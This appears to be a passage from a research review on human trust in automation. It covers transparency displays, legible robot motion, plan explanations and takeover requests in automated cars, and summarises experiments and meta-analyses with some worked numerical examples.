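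One possible remedy is for the machine to show when its confidence is lower. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which 131 undergraduates did a similar vehicle-selection task with an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. For about half of them, the aid marked each recommendation as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The labels brought no overall benefit. When the aid was marked "somewhat" confident, participants rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, and they took longer. The labels changed participants' willingness to agree with the aid rather than their ability to judge its advice. The fuller display of reasons did not change this pattern.

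An explanation given before the work starts may work better. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked 72 students to steer a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of an aid that was right in 28 of the 32 cases that required a turn. They told the students in advance that the aid's advice took into account safety, efficiency and the maritime rules for passing other ships. The students followed the advice more often, and steered more safely, than participants in an earlier study. But the aid in that study did not take the passing rules into account, so the instructions may not explain all of the difference. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence next to its advice did not help.

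### Trust and workload

Participants may trust a machine more because they understand it or merely because it has offered an explanation. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) put 82 people on a virtual military mission with a robot that left the agreed path. Trust fell when the robot gave no reason for the detour but stayed stable when it explained, and participants reported no extra workload from the explanation. The outcome of the detour also affected trust, by a similar amount whether or not the robot had explained itself.

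This result is useful for a machine that has to depart from a plan its partner knows, but it does not show that the participants could predict the next detour or that their trust was calibrated. An explanation that keeps trust from falling is harmful if the robot has made a bad decision and will repeat it.

Higher trust does not reliably lead to more reliance either. Pharmer and colleagues found fairly low correlations between students' trust in the aid and how often they followed it. They also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which found no significant correlation across studies between individuals' trust in automation and their dependence on it. Changes in the automation's reliability affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected dependence. A rise in trust ratings is therefore weak evidence that a display will change people's decisions.

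In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) reports first evidence from simulated teams that trust calibration depends on how much the person and the agent rely on each other, and suggests that acting jointly makes this calibration more accurate. A person who lifts an object with a robot learns about its limits directly, whereas someone who only watches has to infer them from a display.

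Displaying more information has mostly not increased people's workload. Only two of the studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review found that transparency increased it. In one, people looked at the displays for longer at a time. In the other, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical effort, which the researchers attributed to the amount of text. The other studies that reported on workload found no change or a reduction.

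Letting people choose how much a display shows can add to their workload. In Tatasciore and colleagues' first experiment, participants rated their workload higher after the missions where they had this choice. The second experiment did not replicate this result, possibly because participants no longer had to choose before every mission.

### Why the reviews disagree

Two meta-analyses from 2023 appear to contradict each other. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, found clear benefits. In Pharmer and colleagues' summary, introducing or increasing transparency had a large positive effect on the accuracy of the person and machine together, and a medium one on their speed. People also depended more on the automation and had better situation awareness. (Wickens is an author of both papers, so the summary is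 not independent.)

Rajabiyazdi was more sceptical. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she writes that ten comparable studies do not justify concluding that transparency improves task performance on average. The table lists both reviews alongside the others.

| Review | Evidence | Comparison | Result for performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 studies of safety-critical work | Less or more transparency, without pooling | Promising when people judge proposals or supervise |
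| Sargent and colleagues | 81 studies, by Rajabiyazdi's count | Introducing or increasing transparency | Large gain in accuracy, medium gain in speed |
| Rajabiyazdi | 10 of 46 eligible experiments | One added type of information or none | No secure average gain |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 6 experiments on one task | Low or high transparency | Better discrimination, from accepting more correct advice |

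The two meta-analyses differ first in which studies they included. Rajabiyazdi accepted only randomised experiments involving uncertainty and vulnerability, in which researchers disclosed information about the automation in one of several ways she had defined beforehand. In the analysis of ten studies, she compared displays that differed by a single type of information, such as the automation's status. Sargent and colleagues combined very different kinds of transparency, including the raw data behind the advice, confidence ratings and instructions about the algorithm. Using a larger and more varied set of studies can make it easier to detect an overall benefit but harder to tell which addition produced it.

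They also measured different outcomes. Sargent and colleagues examined accuracy and speed, and found that people depended more on the automation. When an aid is usually right, depending on it more is enough to raise accuracy, as in the example of the 100 missions. Rajabiyazdi's category of task performance includes tasks as different as choosing a plan and watching for threats, and some of these don't become easier when people agree with a machine more often.

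Finally, "no secure average gain" is a weaker claim than "no effect". Suppose that ten studies show an average improvement of 0.4 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.25. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so the true average could be a substantial benefit or nothing at all. Now suppose that the true effects also vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.6. The range in which the effect in a new, comparable study should fall is then

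$$0.4 \pm 2.31\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.25^2},$$

or about −1.1 to 1.9. These figures are invented, but they show why a designer can't assume that a display which worked elsewhere will work in a new system. Rajabiyazdi had also not yet assessed study quality or publication bias when she presented her results, or pooled the findings on trust, workload and situation awareness.

Her own experiment adds to the doubt. She asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge the condition of parts in a hydraulic system using a machine-learning aid. The displays showed how heavily the aid weighed each measurement, the rules it followed, or both. She found no evidence that showing this information improved performance, reliance, trust or workload, but with so small a sample she could easily have missed a modest effect.

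Differences in task probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. Van de Merwe and colleagues grouped their studies by task and saw promise in the six where people judged an agent's proposals and the five where they supervised and intervened, but not in the six where they only monitored. People can use a rationale most easily when they have a definite proposal to check and an alternative to choose. The nuclear crews who supervised a whole start-up usually had neither, so they had little to decide even with good information about the agent.

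### Predicting the next action

A person who correctly rejects a recommendation has judged the machine's current action, which is different from predicting its next one. None of the 17 studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review appears, from the measures they list, to have scored participants on predicting the agent's next action. Rajabiyazdi sorted her 46 experiments by task performance, trust, workload and situation awareness, with no separate category for prediction.

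Situation awareness is the nearest substitute for a measure of prediction, because its third part is projection, or anticipating what will happen next. Nine of the 17 studies measured it. Some researchers paused the simulation and asked questions that had correct answers. Others asked people to rate their own awareness, which may reflect confidence more than knowledge. In one study that used both methods, transparency improved the answers but not the ratings.

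The best indirect evidence comes from a study in which people monitored a robotic member of an infantry squad. With a more transparent display, they scored better on comprehension and projection. But projection questions can be about the surroundings as well as the robot, so a person may foresee that the squad will run low on fuel without knowing whether the robot will turn back, carry on or ask for instructions.

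Most of these experiments could easily add a direct test of how well operators predict the machine's behavior. Sarter and Woods came close to this when they asked pilots when to expect the indication that go-around mode had become available. In the boat simulation, the experimenter could pause as fog begins to form and ask the operator whether the agent will slow down, change route or ask her to decide. Over enough cases, comparing the proportion of correct answers with and without each level of the display would show how much each level improves prediction. The agent should ask for a decision in some of the cases, since an operator might predict its routes well and still be surprised by its requests.

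## Experiments on robot movement and external signals

Robotics researchers have tested more directly whether people can tell what a machine will do next. For example, they show someone a robot arm moving towards two objects and ask which one it will take. The arm has no screen, so the person must judge from its movement alone.

### Two inferences in opposite directions

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties of movement that can conflict. Predictable motion matches what an observer expects when she already knows the goal, while legible motion reveals the goal early to one who doesn't. ("Predictable" is narrower here than elsewhere, because it assumes a known goal.)

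Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the mathematics. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, so each trajectory $\xi$ has a cost $C[\xi]$, such as its length. The cheapest trajectory is the most predictable:

$$\text{Predictability}(\xi) = \exp(-C[\xi]).$$

Legibility depends on the probability that the observer gives to the true goal $G^*$ after seeing the movement up to time $t$. The score averages this probability over the whole movement, with a weight $f(t)$ that is larger at the start:

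$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}.$$

To estimate the probability, let $V_G(q)$ be the lowest cost of reaching goal $G$ from position $q$. If the hand started at $S$, is now at $Q$, and all goals were equally likely beforehand, then

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto \exp\big(V_G(S) - V_G(Q)\big).$$

A goal therefore becomes more probable the more the hand has reduced the remaining distance to it.

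### Reaching for one of two cups

Suppose a red cup and a green cup stand 20 cm apart. The robot's hand starts 40 cm back from the midpoint between them and reaches for the green cup, which is on the right. A path's cost is its length, with one unit for every 5 cm. The direct reach is a straight line. The exaggerated reach swings out 15 cm to the right, then curves back to the cup. The table shows the probability that the observer assigns to the green cup.

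| Distance forward | Direct reach | Exaggerated reach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 58% | 77% |
| 20 cm | 71% | 91% |
| 30 cm | 88% | 95% |

If the three moments have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the direct reach scores 0.67 for legibility and the exaggerated reach scores 0.85. But the exaggerated path is about 5 cm longer, which reduces its predictability score to 37 per cent of the direct path's.

The formula also gives high scores to absurd movements. If the hand were 20 cm forward and 40 cm to the right, the observer would, according to the formula, be 97 per cent sure that the robot was reaching for the green cup. A real observer might well conclude that the robot had some other goal, but the formula includes only two.

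### What observers inferred

To test the distinction, the researchers recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects. Some participants, who knew the goal, drew the path they expected and rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

The direct reach matched expectations better than the exaggerated reach, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but the exaggerated reach made the goal easier to infer. Wrong guesses about the goal scored zero, and correct guesses scored more the earlier they were made. The exaggerated reach averaged 6.75, compared with 5.73 for the direct reach and about 2.5 for random guessing. Both effects were small, each accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation.

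HERB was an exception, because its exaggerated reach matched people's expectations at least as well as its direct one. The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. A robot can calculate the most predictable path only if it has an accurate model of what its observer considers efficient, and observers may disagree about what is efficient for an unfamiliar machine.

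Dragan and Srinivasa also tested how far exaggeration helps. They made seven paths for the dot, each allowed to be less efficient than the last, and collected 297 usable responses. Legibility increased with exaggeration up to a moderate level and then stopped improving. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more confident and more often right with the moderate path than with either the direct or the most extreme one. With the extreme path, more of them believed the dot was heading for neither object.

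A robot's movement may be hard to predict even when its goal is obvious. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that jitters or abruptly changes its plan on the way.

### Working beside the robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders beside a moving robot arm, which is harder than watching a video. The robot fetched a coloured cup while participants collected ingredients from bins of the same colour, so they had to work out which cup it was reaching for. Each participant worked with legible motion, predictable motion and "functional" motion, which avoids collisions but takes no account of an observer.

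Coordination time was the time from the start of the robot's movement until the participant identified the right cup. When the cups were close together, coordination time was 33 per cent shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference, because a direct reach already showed which cup was the target.

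With the faster inference, total task time fell slightly but not significantly, partly because some participants who had guessed correctly looked back at the robot to make sure. Participants also rated the collaboration as slightly more fluent with legible than with predictable motion, but this difference was not significant either. In the final comparison, 12 of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion.

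Functional motion did much worse on both coordination time and fluency. But the researchers had put it at a disadvantage by generating several functional paths and deliberately using the least legible one. They also made all the movements last equally long, so the results leave out any time a robot might lose by taking a longer path.

Participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable too, although it was less direct. The researchers suspected that people called a movement "expected" because it had made their job easier, so they showed videos to 16 other people who had no task to coordinate. This group chose the direct reach as the better match to their expectations about 70 per cent of the time. Ratings of how predictable a machine seems may therefore partly measure how easy it was to work with.

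### Which intention to show

Someone walking towards a robot in a corridor needs to know which side it will pass on, but hardly needs to know its destination. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) compared five ways for a robot to move in a corridor two metres wide. Forty-five people walked back and forth while the robot came the other way.

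At each moment, the researchers calculated how closely the person and the robot would pass if neither changed speed or direction. They counted a conflict as resolved once this distance stayed above 80 cm. The table shows how long before the closest approach the conflict was resolved, and how much of the avoiding the robot did.

| What the robot's movement signalled | Conflict resolved | Robot's share of avoidance |
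|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing the one already emerging | 1.63 s before | 23% |
| Passing side, chosen from the person's predicted path | 1.16 s before | 19% |
| Passing side, chosen at random | 1.22 s before | 18% |
| Nothing | 0.28 s before | 14% |
| Destination | 0.08 s before | 9% |

Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing. The direct path to the end of a corridor already reveals the destination, and it leads straight towards the oncoming person.

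The random version is the most informative because people settled on a side almost a second earlier than when the robot gave no signal, even though the pair passed on the customary side only about half the time. This suggests the robot was not just following a convention. But a robot that signals a side also moves out of the way, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the information from the effect of the extra space. The researchers also chose these two measures after the main analysis, which makes the result less secure than one from a planned test.

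Participants' ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot wanted to go did not differ significantly between the five versions. This may have been the wrong question to ask, because "where" suggests a destination.

A second group of 45 people answered questions about a recording on a phone as they walked. With the two adaptive versions, conflicts were resolved 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds when the robot gave no signal. Participants' ratings of the robots did not differ significantly. A robot's movement can apparently help people even when they pay it little attention and do not notice the benefit.

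### Act as expected, or explain

A robot's plan with several steps can look wrong even to a person who knows its goal, because she has a different idea of what the robot can do. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes two remedies. The robot can choose a plan that looks sensible to the person, even if another would be better, or keep its own plan and correct her model of what it can do.

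Let $M^R$ be the robot's model, $M^H$ the person's model of the robot, and $\pi^*$ the robot's best plan. The plan needs explaining if a cheaper one exists in the person's model:

$$C(\pi^*, M^H) > \min_{\pi} C(\pi, M^H).$$

The robot then searches for the smallest set of corrections to $M^H$ that makes $\pi^*$ the best plan there too.

One example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it can drive safely. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To move a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know these requirements sees the tuck as a wasted step. Fetch can't skip this step, as she expects, because it might topple over. The smallest sufficient explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm, and it can leave out the torso.

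Such a short explanation can cause problems later. Suppose she learns from another explanation that driving also requires a lowered torso. She still doesn't know that tucking lowers it, so she now thinks the original plan is missing a step. If Fetch had mentioned this effect of tucking in its first explanation, the second would not have made her doubt the plan. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can invalidate it. Monotonic explanations are usually longer, so they are more useful for a robot that will work with the same person for months than for one that will meet her once.

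The calculation assumes that the robot knows the person's mental model and that the person can find the best plan as well as the robot can. Both are strong assumptions, since mental models are hard to measure.

An empirical study also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) examined whether people explain plans in this way. Participants played a robot inside a damaged building and explained 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking corrections on it. Of the 22 participants whose answers counted, 12 could mark as much as they liked and mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other 10 had to use as little information as possible and mostly gave the smallest sufficient correction. Many participants also added written comments, and they were less sure that map corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary.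 The results support the theory as an account of how people explain plans, but they do not show that such explanations help the people receiving them predict a robot better.

People may still want an explanation when a robot acts as expected. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017), 27 people played the commander of a similar mission. They asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's plan was the best one according to their own map. They may not have been able to tell it was the best without a lot of checking.

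### Movement and explicit signals

An explicit signal can show things that movement can't, such as a reason or a route several turns ahead. Like the screen displays in the simulated missions, it shows intent directly, but it appears in the space the person and the machine share. A robot can signal with lights, project its path onto the floor or send the path to an augmented-reality headset, which draws it over the wearer's view of the room. An automated car can carry an external display that shows pedestrians it is giving way.

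Such a signal could remove the conflict between predictability and legibility. Suppose the robot shines a light on the cup it is about to take, and the light falls on the right cup 95 per cent of the time. If the light falls on the green cup, an observer who knows this is 95 per cent sure, before the hand moves, that the robot will take that cup, so the robot can reach for it directly. However, she must have learned what the light means and be looking at it.

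Researchers disagree about whether external displays on cars add anything to what the car's motion already tells pedestrians. Part of the answer depends on when the pedestrian sees the display. Suppose it reads "giving way" in 95 per cent of the cases where the car will stop and 5 per cent of those where it won't, and that this holds however the car is moving. (These figures are invented.)

| What the car's motion suggests | Chance of stopping, from motion alone | With the display |
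|---|---|---|
| Slowing early and clearly | 90% | 99% |
| Still too far away to tell | 50% | 95% |
| Close and not slowing | 10% | 68% |

The display adds a great deal while the car is still far away, but little once the car is visibly braking. An experiment could therefore support either using displays or relying on motion, depending on how far away the car is when pedestrians have to decide.

The robot studies offer indirect evidence for both views. In the corridor, movement alone led people to settle on a side earlier, even when they were busy with a phone and might have missed a written message. In the tea study, some people looked back to check even after a legible movement had led them to the right cup, and a light on the cup might have made that check unnecessary. But neither study included an explicit signal or a car, and misreading a car is far more dangerous for a pedestrian than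 choosing the wrong cup.

Trusting the display can also be dangerous, as the last row of the table shows. When a car is close and not slowing, its motion alone suggests a 10 per cent chance that it will stop, but a pedestrian who trusts the display would put the chance at 68 per cent. If the display is less reliable in those cases, for example because the car has not detected her, she may step into the road when the car's motion alone would have kept her on the kerb.

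## Experiments on requests to take over a car

A driver who receives a takeover request may have to take control of the car within seconds, whether or not she expected the request. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on such requests, nearly all in simulators. Most measured how quickly drivers respond, and only a few tested whether drivers do better when they can foresee the request.

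### From the signal to steady control

In a typical experiment, the participant reads or plays a game while the simulated car drives. A tone sounds because a crashed vehicle is blocking the lane ahead. She has to notice the tone, look up, work out what is happening, choose a response, put her hands and feet back on the controls, and steer or brake. She needs more time after that to drive steadily.

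Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The time budget is the time from the request until the system reaches its limit, such as the moment the car would hit an obstacle. Quality of control is how well the driver drives after taking over, including how hard she brakes, how close she comes to the obstacle and how much she wanders in her lane.

Researchers measure takeover time in different ways. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles. Some researchers measure until the first sign of physical readiness, such as hands on the wheel. Others measure until the driver makes a conscious input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition because drivers return their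 hands to the wheel in about the same time whatever the situation, perhaps by reflex.

A simple calculation shows how the three measures are related. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed $v$ with a time budget $B$, and the driver starts braking after a takeover time $T$. She has a distance of $v(B-T)$ left, so to stop in time she needs a steady deceleration of

$$a = \frac{v}{2(B-T)}.$$

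At 100 km/h with a time budget of 7 seconds, a driver who responds after 2.7 seconds has to brake firmly, at 3.2 m/s². One who responds after 5 seconds has to make an emergency stop, at 6.9 m/s². With a time budget of 10 seconds, the slower driver would need only 2.8 m/s².

A fast response can still be poor if the driver brakes or swerves violently or chooses the wrong action. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied how drivers decide whether to follow a car's suggestions. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, their choices came close to the best available, judged by the gains and losses that people had assigned to each outcome in a survey. Drivers with less time tended to make simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding a collision, whatever the car suggested.

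### What makes drivers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest analysis of takeover times. It covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The table shows what happened when one condition in a study changed and the others stayed the same.

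| Comparison | Change in takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Request instead of no request | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| Visual task with hands free instead of no task | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |
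| Eyes closed instead of alert | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Request that drivers could anticipate | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |

Drivers take longer to take over the car when they have more time to do so. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a driver's ability to respond quickly from her motivation to do so. With time to spare, she may check her mirrors and adjust her seat before taking the wheel. The distinction may also explain why the analysis found no consistent effect of age, since older drivers may have slower reactions but choose to respond promptly.

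Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model that combines several conditions. It predicts an average take-over time of 2.15 seconds when the request is urgent and includes a sound, the driver is doing a visual task with her hands free, and there is no other traffic to consider. The average rises to 2.71 seconds if she is holding a device, or to 3.43 if instead the request is not urgent. Such differences are therefore hard to interpret unless the time budget is known.

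The table's figure for anticipated requests is the most direct estimate of how much predictability speeds up takeovers. It covers requests that came at regular intervals or that drivers could foresee from the traffic or the weather. The gain of about half a second is plausible but uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tested each comparison with a method that counts every study equally and can't give a statistically significant result with fewer than six studies. Even if five studies all found an effect in the same direction, the probability of a result that extreme by chance would be $2 \times 0.5^5$, or about 6 per cent, just above the usual 5 per cent limit.

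### A handover every six minutes

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied regular handovers in a motion-based simulator and reported results for 37 drivers. In one motorway drive, the automation repeatedly ran for six minutes, then switched off and left the driver in control for one minute. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for at least ten seconds.

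After a regular handover, drivers' attention to the road was steadier and they made more small steering corrections. They also drove slightly faster, averaging 118 km/h compared with 113. Their position in the lane varied less, but this difference was not significant. In both drives, they took about 10 seconds to resume active steering, overcorrected for another 10 to 15 seconds, and did not settle until 35 to 40 seconds after the handover.

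Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers regain control better when they expect the automation to switch off. They reported no measure of trust, so the experiment supports only a claim about control.

Even that claim is weaker than it looks, because the difference may come from inattention rather than surprise. The gaze rule transferred control when drivers had been looking away, whereas drivers at the end of six minutes could have been looking anywhere. The statistical comparison also used only the first handover in each drive, when drivers could not yet have learned the six-minute interval unless they had been told about it. The steering result is ambiguous too, since frequent small corrections usually indicate a demanding task, although Merat and colleagues interpret them here as better control.

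Drivers could also learn to predict the gaze rule. By the third time it switched the automation off, about half of them had learned that looking away caused the handover and that they could prevent it by watching the road. The rule is good for attention but makes little sense for a Level 3 car, whose selling point is that the driver can look away.

### Advance notice and countdowns

Merat and colleagues acknowledge that switching the automation off at regular intervals isn't practical. A car can more easily give notice of a specific handover, such as one at the end of the motorway. In a study that Zhang and colleagues cite, Politis and colleagues gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds.

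This is among the slowest averages in the literature, but it left drivers 40 seconds before the countdown ended, about as long as Merat and colleagues' drivers needed to steady their steering. Even a driver who took two standard deviations longer than average would have had 21 seconds left. With ten seconds' warning, a driver reaches the system's limit well before her steering is steady. The countdown gives drivers more choice about when to start taking over, but takeover times alone do not show how well they drive afterwards or whether they trust the car more.

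Few researchers have studied planned handovers, even though these should be more common than emergencies. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the car until it prompted them to resume control in non-urgent situations. They took much longer than drivers in studies of urgent takeovers, and those reading took longer than those monitoring.

A takeover request can also come too early. According to Liang and colleagues' review, drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and decide not to respond. The review reports that outcomes improve as the time budget rises above the driver's takeover time, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. A two-stage request might avoid this problem. The first message would tell the driver to get ready, and only the second would require her to act, so a clear road would be no reason to dismiss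 the first.

### Familiarity with requests

A driver who has never received a takeover request cannot predict what it will sound like or how much time she will have. The second takeover in a study was about a second faster than the first, which is nearly twice the estimated gain from anticipating a request. Practice helps drivers learn the system in general, but it also prepares them for the particular test, and the experiments do not separate these effects.

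Drivers can also gain familiarity through deliberate training. The RAC Foundation's *Introducing CHAT (CHeck, Assess and Takeover)* describes a procedure that teaches drivers to recall the checks they should make before taking control. Emily Shaw of the University of Nottingham, who led the research, reports that the training improved both drivers' behaviour and their understanding of what the car can do. An improvement in both would suggest that drivers learned more than a quick reaction to a sound, but the people who developed the procedure also assessed it.

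Trust changes differently from speed over repeated requests. Hergeth and colleagues found that the first request to take over strongly reduced drivers' trust, which then rose between the first and eighth requests (reported in Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021, *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*). Drivers may at first see a request as evidence that the car has failed, and later learn that requests are a normal part of the system. If so, introducing drivers to requests beforehand should make the initial drop smaller.

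Ayoub and colleagues also cite an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues that complicates this explanation. People who had received no requests on their first drive did not lose trust when they received some on their second. The first drive may have made them confident enough in the car that later requests did not lower their trust. That confidence would be harmful if they also overestimated what the car could handle.

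Ayoub and colleagues found a similar lasting effect with videos. They showed 42 people ten clips in which an automated car either always succeeded or always failed, followed by twenty with mixed results. People's trust ratings quickly adjusted to the car's actual accuracy, but their choices about whether to take over still depended on which ten clips they had seen first.

### Requests made unpredictable on purpose

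Many experimenters try to prevent participants from foreseeing a request. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tested 57 drivers who each took over nine times to avoid a collision ahead. The request came at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started, so that participants could not learn a fixed interval. In *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance*, a simulator study with 45 drivers, el Jouhri, el Sharkawy and colleagues (2023) used a different traffic situation for each of four requests, so that drivers would not respond from habit.

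Experimenters have good reasons to keep the timing of the request unpredictable. If a participant knows that the tone will sound after 45 seconds, she may stop playing the game after 40, and the experimenter can no longer measure how the game affects her response. But an experiment designed this way can't show how much predictability helps drivers.

In their meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues left out 16 papers in which the request and its visible cause appeared at different moments, because they could not tell which one drivers had responded to. In one of these papers, drivers could see the obstacle three seconds before the request. This rule is sensible for measuring takeover time, but it excludes many of the cases in which a driver could see that a request was likely.

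Drivers can partly anticipate a request even when its timing is random. After a few rounds in Liang and colleagues' experiment, a driver could be fairly sure that a request would come within a minute. If she had already waited 45 seconds, the request would come after another 7.5 seconds on average. A commuter who has not received a request for weeks is much less prepared, so the results probably overestimate how well drivers would respond to a sudden sensor fault on a long drive.

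The results may be too pessimistic for planned handovers, and they partly measure the wrong thing. A driver who knows that the motorway ends in five minutes can finish her email, look up and take the wheel before any chime sounds, so her takeover time, measured from the chime, might be zero or even negative. It would be more useful to measure where she looks in the minute before the motorway ends, how steadily she drives in the minute after, and whether she predicted the handover correctly. An experiment could give half of the drivers five minutes' notice and the rest none, with the same final chime for everyone.

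In the randomised experiment, drivers had the best safety measures and ratings when about 5 to 6 seconds remained after they took over. Liang and colleagues call this remaining time the takeover buffer. They suggest that a car should set the time budget by predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a suitable buffer. A driver likely to need 4 seconds would then get 9 or 10.

However, the time budget was always 7 seconds, so the buffer was what remained after the driver's takeover time. A driver with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds had taken over within 1 to 2 seconds. These drivers may have done well because they were more skilled or in easier traffic, not because they had a longer buffer. The proposal is reasonable, but testing it requires an experiment that gives different time budgets to drivers with similar takeover times.

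### False alarms and missed requests

A car can violate a driver's expectations by requesting a takeover when there is no hazard, or by failing to request one when there is. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022) compared these errors in a simulator, using data from 59 students who each went through eight events involving hazards such as deer, cyclists and roadworks. One group received a correct request every time. For the second group, four of the eight requests were false alarms, and for the third, the car missed four of the eight hazards.

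The students rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds. Trust averaged 7.97 with correct requests, 7.70 with false alarms and 5.60 with missed requests. Only the missed requests reduced trust significantly. The researchers had told students that the car might make the kind of mistake they would experience, so the groups differed in what they expected as well as in what happened.

The ratings seem reasonable, because a missed hazard might put a driver in danger, while a false alarm only interrupts her game. Lower trust in a car that misses half of the hazards therefore indicates better calibration. But the ratings do not show how well the students drove, or whether months of false alarms would slow a driver's responses.

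Half of the requests can easily be false when real hazards are rare. In an invented example, a car assesses 10,000 stretches of road, of which 10 require the driver to take over. If it detects 90 per cent of the hazards and wrongly reports one on 0.1 per cent of the other stretches, it makes 9 correct requests and about 10 false ones. To miss fewer hazards, a designer might make the car more sensitive, so that it detects 99 per cent of them but gives false alarms on 0.5 per cent of the safe stretches. It would then make about 10 correct requests and 50 false ones.

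The experiment suggests that drivers tolerate false alarms better than missed requests, which supports making the car more sensitive. It does not show how sensitive designers can make it, because no participant received five false requests for every correct one.

### Naming the action and giving the reason

The contents of a request can also help a driver predict what she has to do. El Jouhri and colleagues gave one group a sound alone, and two others the same sound with coloured lights and a display showing a brake pedal and the word "Brake". The groups with the display responded faster, trusted the system more and understood their task better. The colour of the lights, red or blue, made no significant difference to their responses. However, braking was always the right response, and because the lights and the display appeared together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

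Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, tested whether naming the action more precisely helps. Their 45 participants watched driving videos and pressed buttons to change lane or speed. Beforehand, a cue indicated either which of the two tasks was coming or only that one of the two was coming. In half of the trials, participants were then interrupted, as a driver might be by a ringing phone, and had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word before they could respond.

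Participants responded 50 milliseconds faster when the cue named the task. An interruption reduced this benefit to 37 milliseconds, and the benefit also shrank with practice. Even the larger benefit is small compared with a takeover time of two or three seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels only 1.4 metres in 50 milliseconds. The experiment shows how people prepare for a task, but it involved no driving, and a real driver could ignore the phone.

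Listening to a reason could take a driver more time than the reason saves. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, had 30 people drive with small humanoid robots that announced events aloud. One robot said what was happening and why together, while the other said only what was happening and waited for the driver to ask for more. For half of the drivers, the robots' statements were all accurate. For the rest, one in three was wrong.

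Drivers with accurate robots took control 1.54 seconds after the spoken request ended, compared with 2.45 seconds for those with inaccurate ones. Giving the reason made no difference to this time, but the measurement excluded the length of the message itself. When the information was unreliable, drivers reached higher speeds after hearing the full explanation, about 90 km/h compared with 85 km/h. Steering did not differ significantly.

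Taylor and colleagues treated obeying the request as a sign of trust. When the robot gave only the "what", drivers with inaccurate information obeyed less often than those with accurate information. When it also gave the "why", they obeyed just as often whether or not the information was accurate. This fits the earlier finding that reasons can persuade people without helping them detect mistakes. However, drivers ignored only nine of 240 requests, so the result depends on few decisions. Everyone also heard the full explanations first, and trust ratings did not differ between the two types of robot.

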